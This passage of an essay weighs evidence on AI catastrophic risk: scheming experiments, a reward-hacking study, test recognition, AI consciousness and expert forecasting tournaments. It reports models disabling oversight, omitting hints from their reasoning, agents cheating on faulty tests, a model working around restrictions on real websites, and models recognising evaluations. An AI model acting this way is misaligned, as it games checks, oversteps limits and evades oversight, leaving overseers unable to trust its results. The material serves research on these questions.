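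Suppose Leila thinks there is a 70% chance that lessons from weaker AI systems will carry over to systems that could defeat humanity. If they do, she puts the risk at 1%, because the tests have gone well. If they don't, she puts it at 30%. Her overall estimate is therefore 9.7%. Another thousand good results of the same kind might lower the 1% almost to zero, but her overall estimate would still be about 9%. To lower it much further, she needs evidence that the lessons carry over.

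### Which observations would separate the two sides

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky has a listener sketch five stages. In the first, models are too simple to consider wiping anyone out. In the second, they sometimes talk about it but have no deep drive to do it, and companies train them to stop. In the third, models have more coherent goals, though developers may still be able to train some of these away. In the fourth, they are clever enough to hide the goals their developers would object to. In the fifth, they are strong enough to win, and they act.

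Contrary to the Mechanize complaint, this sketch does predict something about the period before the end, namely that some visible trouble should appear first and then become rarer. But we would see much the same if AI were really getting safer, because developers would notice early problems and fix them. To tell which side is right, we need observations that are more likely on one view than on the other. The two sides disagree mainly about whether training gives AI motives that last as it becomes more capable, or brittle ones that match people's wishes only in conditions similar to the training.

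| Possible observation | Which view it would favour |
|---|---|
| Safety methods from one generation of models work on the next without new repairs | Lasting motives |
| Models behave equally well when they have good reason to think nobody is watching | Lasting motives |
| Researchers learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings, and the goals match its conduct | Lasting motives |
| A model pursues the same unintended aim across many unrelated tasks | Brittle motives |
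| Training against one kind of misconduct stops it in tests but not in real use | Brittle motives |

The two sides would still have to put probabilities on their predictions. Suppose pessimists give a 60% chance that someone will discover, by 2029, a widely used model that pursues one unintended aim across many tasks and conceals it, while optimists give a 15% chance. Finding such a model by then would favour the pessimists by 4 to 1, and not finding one would favour the optimists by a little over 2 to 1. Barnett and colleagues could fairly ask Yudkowsky and Soares for such a number, and should give one themselves.

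### How good is the evidence from experiments?

Much of the evidence about bad behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers put a model in an invented situation and watch what it does. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, examine this research from within the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. They focus on scheming, or "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They consider it possible in theory and worth studying, but find the methods so far too loose for strong claims either way.

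They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such a pair would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as a believer and taught a chimpanzee called Nim. When he went through recordings of every session, he found the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

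A striking story about one AI model has the same weakness as the story about the swan. Suppose researchers run a scenario 1,000 times and report only that the model schemed. If it appears to scheme once in 1,000 runs on average, perhaps through random variation, they have a 63% chance of getting at least one such story. If the average is five in 1,000, the chance is 99%. A story is therefore less than 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate, which makes it weak evidence for that rate. A report that the model schemed in exactly five of the 1,000 runs is much stronger evidence, because that result is nearly 60 times as likely at the higher rate.

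Summerfield and colleagues also ask which more mundane explanations each experiment rules out. In one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. Some models then took unethical steps towards it, such as disabling oversight. This shows that they were able to do so, but they may only have been following an emphatic instruction. In other studies, researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question. Models often used the hint, but mentioned it in their written reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time. Some people interpret this as an attempt to deceive, but it may also be that written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model gets its answers.

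Experiments can be much better than this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task by themselves. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plans before collecting the data. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating to pass, but an agent could honestly accept the failure or report the fault.

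In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. The rate was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, and 4% among those who saw only honest work. To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", but they copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted". Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught nearly every cheat, with 59 of 172 agents cheating after they saw a cheat in the record.

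Because only the label changed, the experiment shows that acceptance itself made agents cheat more. They may also have cheated more because the accepted cheat showed them a method that worked. A test of a single agent could have missed this, because the same model with the same instructions behaved well alone but badly alongside other agents. However, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In large networks of agents, where the cheats carried no label, all 3,055 agents also followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

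The result is of limited help in settling the dispute between Mechanize and its opponents. People tend to copy what their group tolerates, and Vaid predicted from research on people that the agents would too. But the agents' training also produced obedience under one set of conditions and not under another, as would be expected if their motives were brittle. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. None of the agents needed a hidden long-term goal to behave as they did, so the study is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would have one.

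Incidents outside the laboratory avoid the common objection that the models may only have been playing a part in an obviously invented story. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report is strong evidence that training does not yet make models respect limits reliably. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because a model that is just too eager to finish its task would act the same way. A list of incidents also has no control group, and how much it shows depends on how many tasks went well.

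Few of these findings have had an outside check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Nine of the ten included a serious discussion of their limitations. This was a pilot study in which one person judged the papers, but even this small sample suggests that fewer than about 28% of such papers cite such a check.

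Navaie also argues that safety claims need stronger evidence than claims about what a model can do, because a safety claim is a claim that something will never happen. Solving a problem once is enough to show that a model can solve it. But to be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, we need about 3,000 uses in a row without one. For commercial aircraft, the target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours, and establishing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours. Engineers make up the difference with their understanding of how aircraft fail, but nobody yet understands language models that well.

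### When a model recognises the test

Even 3,000 successes prove little if the model detected that it was being tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor had. The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but those scores are somewhat less reassuring for the newer one.

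If a model can tell that it is being tested, the test shows less about how it behaves elsewhere. How much less depends on whether the model acts on what it knows. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models could tell tests from real conversations very well when researchers asked them to. A model might have this ability without ever changing its behaviour because of it.

Take the engineer who thought there was a 10% chance that her model had a hidden goal. Her test caught 40% of models with a hidden goal and wrongly failed 5% of the others, so a pass lowered her estimate to 6.6%. If models with hidden goals recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever they did, the test would catch only 20% of them, and a pass would lower her estimate only to 8.6%. If they recognised it every time, a pass would slightly raise her estimate, to 10.5%, because only models without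 a hidden goal would fail.

Navaie writes that passing a test "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The calculation shows that this would require a test so easy to recognise that deceptive models passed it more often than honest ones, and a failure would then be evidence of honesty. In practice, models' ability to recognise tests mostly makes good results less informative. Researchers can recover some of this information by making tests harder to distinguish from real use, and by checking whether models behave differently when they show signs of recognising a test.

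### Consciousness

People who argue about whether an AI is conscious do not agree on which observations would count as evidence. In *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Tom McClelland concludes that nobody can justify a verdict on whether AI could be conscious.

McClelland's argument starts from the fact that scientists have learned about consciousness by studying humans and other animals. Some philosophers think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a suitable computer could be conscious. Others think it requires something biological. In every creature known to be conscious, the processing happens in living tissue, so the findings fit both views equally well. Anyone who extends them to a computer, or refuses to, is going beyond the evidence.

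The Digital Consciousness Model, built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers 13 perspectives on consciousness and more than 200 indicators, which are observable features that at least one perspective treats as evidence for or against consciousness. For each perspective, the model starts with a prior probability that a system is conscious and updates it based on which indicators experts think the system has. It then averages the results, giving more weight to perspectives that experts find more plausible. Rethink Priorities applied the model to language models from 2024 and found that the evidence was against their being conscious, but not decisively. The evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger.

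An example shows how the two approaches are related. Suppose Maria has 40% credence that a certain kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, and 60% that only living things can be conscious. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular AI has this processing, so her credence that it is conscious is 8%. If engineers then establish that the AI has this processing, her credence should rise to 40%. No further study of the AI's processing or behaviour can raise it above that, because what the engineers found was just as probable on either view. She would need a reason to change her 40% credence in the first view, and McClelland argues that science cannot provide one.

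She did learn something from the engineers, though, because her credence rose fivefold. Someone who had started at 10% instead of 40% would have seen the same proportional rise, from 2% to 10%. Indicators are therefore more useful for comparing one AI with another than for saying how likely either is to be conscious. The comparison between ELIZA and modern language models is one example, and the researchers put more weight on how the evidence changes the probabilities than on their final values.

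McClelland's agnosticism between the two views is convincing, but an agnostic still has to decide how to treat AI systems. Refusing to name a probability is closer to holding a range than to naming 50%. If Maria's range for the AI is 2% to 40%, she can support easy precautions that would be worthwhile anywhere in that range, such as letting a model end an abusive conversation. Her range doesn't settle whether to give the AI legal rights that would restrict what people may do with it, and watching the model for longer would not narrow the range.

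## What experts and forecasters say, and whether argument moves them

Readers who find this evidence hard to weigh may prefer to rely on experts, who know the subject, or on superforecasters, who have a good forecasting record on other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and offered them money for forecasting dangers to humanity accurately and for persuading one another.

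Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields. From June to October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, explaining their reasons in writing. For the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and any fall in the world's population below 5,000 counted as extinction. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

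| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. They disagreed less about what to do, and both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

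Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. In support of the second explanation, the paper reports that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

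The extreme long-range forecasts also fit some pessimists' view that AI will behave well until it is very powerful. That view doesn't explain why the worried participants misjudged everyone else's forecasts.

The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning had faded from memory. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

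The experts' median of 3% might also have been different with another group of experts. About 42% of those who took part had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters.

### Scoring a forecast about 2100

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In the basic version, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Both teams can learn their scores within days.

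The reasoning is that if the other team is skilled and trying to find the right answer, the best way to predict its forecast is to look for the right answer too. The paper calls this a "silver standard", since the gold standard would be to compare forecasts with what happens.

When teams are scored on how well they predict each other's forecasts, people can score well by agreeing on a wrong answer. If everyone on both teams expects the other team to say 3%, anyone who predicts 3% gets a perfect score, however large or small the real danger is. A member who finds a good reason to say 20% would score worse by acting on it, unless the other team is likely to find the same reason. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose ground rules to discourage collusion and lazy guessing, but even honest, hard-working teams can make the same mistake and still score well.

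In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people.

This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term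 questions and beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy on those questions doesn't favour either side.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated eleven people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the worried participants. The two groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, held in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

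At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

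Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, including that the two sides had not understood each other. At the end, each participant wrote down the three best arguments for both sides. The summaries mostly matched what the other side had written for itself, so misunderstanding did not explain most of the disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics did not mention one argument on the worried group's list, that survival also requires many things to go right, which Cappelen and colleagues argue with their survival stories.

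Another explanation was that the two sides expected different things in the near future. If so, events before 2030 should bring their views closer. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's credence) and made forecasts on the most promising ones. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

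Conservation of expected evidence explains why it is so hard to do better. Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Ruth puts it at 1%. Both think there is a 25% chance that AI will reach some dangerous milestone by 2030. Ana would move to 40% if it did and 20% if it did not, while Ruth would move to 2.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them, now 24 points, would grow to 37.5 if AI reached the milestone and shrink to 19.5 if it did not. The average of those two figures, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 24. This average always equals the current gap when two people agree on how likely a result is and the more worried one would remain more worried either way.

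Ana and Ruth can expect to converge only if they also disagree about whether AI will reach the milestone. Suppose Ana thinks this is 80% likely, and her estimate would become 28% if it happened and 13% if it did not. Ruth thinks it is 10% likely, and her estimate would become 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them would shrink to 22.5 points if AI reached the milestone and 12.5 if it did not. In the 2022 tournament, however, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future, so few questions would divide them in this way.

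The two sides also wanted different evidence. Questions about alignment research mattered most to worried participants, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Results on economic growth and most measures of AI's abilities, which people often argue about, would do little to change either side's views.

### Agreement over a thousand years

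The third explanation, that the two sides had different expectations about the more distant future, fit the results better. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

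The researchers then asked about the next thousand years and included more kinds of harm: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

This question covers both a longer period and a wider range of outcomes, so it is unclear which brought the answers closer together. The longer period seems to have mattered, because when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, a less extreme outcome than killing everyone, the medians were still 32% and 1%. Both sides may therefore expect serious trouble from AI and disagree mainly about whether it will come within decades or centuries. That difference matters a great deal for policy, because an expensive precaution is harder to justify now if the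 danger is centuries away.

The last explanation was that the two sides see the world differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived on their continents, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Some of this difference may reflect the positions they were defending. People who predict something unprecedented need a theory to explain why the future will differ from the past, because they can't simply point to history as people who predict more of the same can.

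One reader argued that if such an argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often good arguments change people's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Suppose a sound argument has a 40% chance of moving committed sceptics and an unsound one has a 15% chance. If an argument fails to move them, that favours the view that it is unsound by only 1.4 to 1. The sceptics' arguments did not move the worried group much either, which by the same reasoning counts against the sceptics' arguments.

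### Finding better questions

If most near-term questions would change few minds, the exceptions are worth looking for. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named an event that would greatly change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then another event that would matter if the first happened, and so on. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of questions in which each branch assumes the answers before it. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise forecasting questions.

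They ranked the questions by their value of information, which measures how much the answer is expected to change a forecaster's credence. A question has a low value if it asks about an event that would change the credence a lot but almost certainly won't happen, because the forecaster will probably learn nothing surprising.

Information theory offers a standard way to calculate such a value. It measures the uncertainty in a credence p as:

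H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

H is highest, at 1, for a credence of 50%, and falls to 0 for complete certainty. Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. The value of the answer is the uncertainty about U now, minus the average uncertainty that will remain afterwards:

value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not-C) × H(P(U|not-C))]

Rosenberg and colleagues give numbers for a crux that would be useful to a worried participant, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of the crux event at 20%. If the event happens, the participant will lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it does not, they will raise it to 29.7%. Their uncertainty is now 0.811 bits. It would fall to 0.335 bits after the event and rise to 0.878 bits without it, for an average of 0.769 bits when weighted by probability. Learning whether the event happens is therefore worth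 0.042 bits. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

In the corresponding example, a sceptic starts at 1% and moves to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happens, or to 0.41% if it does not. By the same formula, this crux is worth about 9% as much as an oracle. It would move the sceptic by less than three percentage points, but the oracle would also have much less uncertainty to remove. Both results fit the range of 5% to 10% that Rosenberg and colleagues report for a good crux.

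McCaslin and colleagues tested whether the interviews had produced better questions by asking eight superforecasters to rate 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions.

| Question | Where it came from | Value, as a share of an oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
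| Will AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050, at a cost of more than $5 million? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will a computer pass the Turing test in Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor? | Website | 0.27% |
| Will machines match human intelligence? | Website | 0.14% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones from the websites. If the two sources were equally good, a difference that large would turn up about 2.5% of the time. But all the ratings came from eight superforecasters, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, and the website questions weren't chosen to reveal the chance of extinction. Both kinds of question were also only slightly informative, and even the best one leaves most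 of the uncertainty in place.

Forecasters also have to decide whether a warning event should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. In the study, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if one of these events happened as if it did not. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, because a frightening accident would show that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also persuade governments to act and so reduce the danger.

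### What a larger panel says in 2026

The institute now regularly surveys a bigger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It also asks members of the public the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth survey, from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required an AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

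The survey also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months. Nobody had organised a debate between them, but AI had advanced a great deal. This suggests that the sceptics in the earlier projects respond more to events than to arguments, and were not simply stubborn. However, people can watch AI's importance grow, which makes it easier to update on than the risk of extinction.

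The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, asked about danger. It described a slow future, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
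|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get an overall estimate of the risk, a reader has to weight each row by how likely they think that future is. Someone who thinks rapid progress 30% likely and slow progress 70% likely gets a 4.4% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If news about AI raises their probability of rapid progress to 60%, the result rises to 6.8%. Readers can't tell from these figures whether experts have become less worried since 2022, when the tournament's AI experts gave 12%, because this panel consists of different people.

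The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

Superforecasters do expect some kinds of harm from AI. The survey asked whether AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Because superforecasters and experts both expect such an event, it would do little to settle their disagreement about much larger ones.

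### What does a stated probability measure?

All these figures are evidence of what people believe only if the numbers they give reflect their beliefs. The institute found a reason to doubt this when it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" and gave them examples for comparison, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. This time the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

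These answers would justify very different policies. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a 2% chance justifies spending up to $200 billion to prevent it, while a 1 in 30 million chance justifies only about $330,000.

The most likely explanation is that most of these people had no definite probability in mind and were influenced by how the question was asked. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage, because it looks small, and one in a million when asked for odds, because it sounds unlikely. The examples may also have affected the answers, since most were of very rare events. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some people the rare examples in percentages, and others a "1-in-X" question with examples of common events.

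A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker for experts, who had mostly considered the subject already, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the follow-up tested neither group, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. Until somebody runs the same test on experts, there is less reason to trust their 3% estimate than its precision suggests.

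Readers can also misinterpret a forecast if they don't know what question the experts were asked. In the first survey of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. On average, experts expected 23% to choose "rapid". *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's November 2025 post launching the panel, reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

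Answers to even a carefully worded question may partly reflect what people's peers think. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people sensibly treat a change of mind by those whose judgement they trust as a sign that they have learned something. But it also means that the members of a group may each be waiting for the others to change their minds first.

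## How well past forecasts did, and whether skill carries over

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. One way to choose between them is to compare the two groups' earlier forecasts, but few people have made long-range forecasts that can be scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, looked at old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to judge, the data needed to check the others could be hard to find, and forecasters rarely gave a probability.

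Some past forecasts were clear enough to check. One example Open Philanthropy published with the study is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. But one good forecast with no probability attached isn't enough to tell whether its author was skilled or lucky.

### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

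In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions made since 1950 of when a machine would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. The predictions often differed by fifty years, even among experts.

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. The data partly supported this, since 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

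Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. They argued that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and that people who predict human-level AI get almost no feedback. The explanation is convincing, but the study mostly compared predictions with one another, because few of the predicted dates had passed. Experts and non-experts could have made similar predictions overall and still differed in accuracy. The study also reduced each prediction to a single year, which loses information. AI Impacts (2015) reinterpreted the same data and noted that people who say AI will come "within about 100 years" may not mean that it will take 100 years.

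Someone who repeated the usual guess in 2012 would have named a year between 2028 and 2037, which now looks reasonable. The same guess made in 1960 or 1980 turned out to be wrong. If forecasters always predict that advanced AI is the same number of years away, they will probably be right eventually, so they deserve little credit when they are.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes only work and money from progress that needs a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of progress that needs an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close, given how long mathematicians had been trying. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the 153 years without a proof, would have given an 8% chance of one in the next 14 years. Claude and Levent Alpöge produced a computer-checked proof in the fourteenth year, as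 Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026.

### Who could see 25 years ahead?

Better evidence comes from a small exercise that Philip Tetlock ran alongside a larger study of political experts. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, and also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers once the 25 years were up, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

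The table shows average penalties under the squared scoring rule, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The "base rate" rows show the penalty a forecaster would have received by using the frequency with which such changes later occurred as the probability for every case. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
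|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists and other forecasters both did far better than coin-flipping, even at 25 years, but specialists beat the others only on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

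These results depend on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The researchers suggest that nuclear specialists did better because bomb engineering is better understood than the politics of secession. If so, long-range skill depends on a good understanding of causes, and people disagree about what would cause an AI catastrophe.

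The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, and the others gave 13% and 18%. For the next 100 years, the averages were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so the specialists' good record doesn't help anyone choose a figure for 2097.

The absence of nuclear war since 1997 also does little to show which group was right about the first 25 years. On average, the specialists gave an 89% chance of no nuclear war in that period and the others gave 82%, so the outcome favours the specialists by less than 1.1 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of getting through all 25 years without a nuclear war.

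### The first scores from the tournament

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 2022 tournament's forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions include four benchmarks of AI's abilities, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

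| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

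Experts did better than superforecasters on all four outcomes. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio, and the four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. That overstates the evidence, because the outcomes were not independent. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four.

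Experts and superforecasters both expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but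 still no better than extending the trend.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust but, as the previous section noted, it found no correlation between the two. Still, 38 questions covering three years are too short a test to prove that skill never carries over. More questions will come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

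### What a gold medal is worth as evidence

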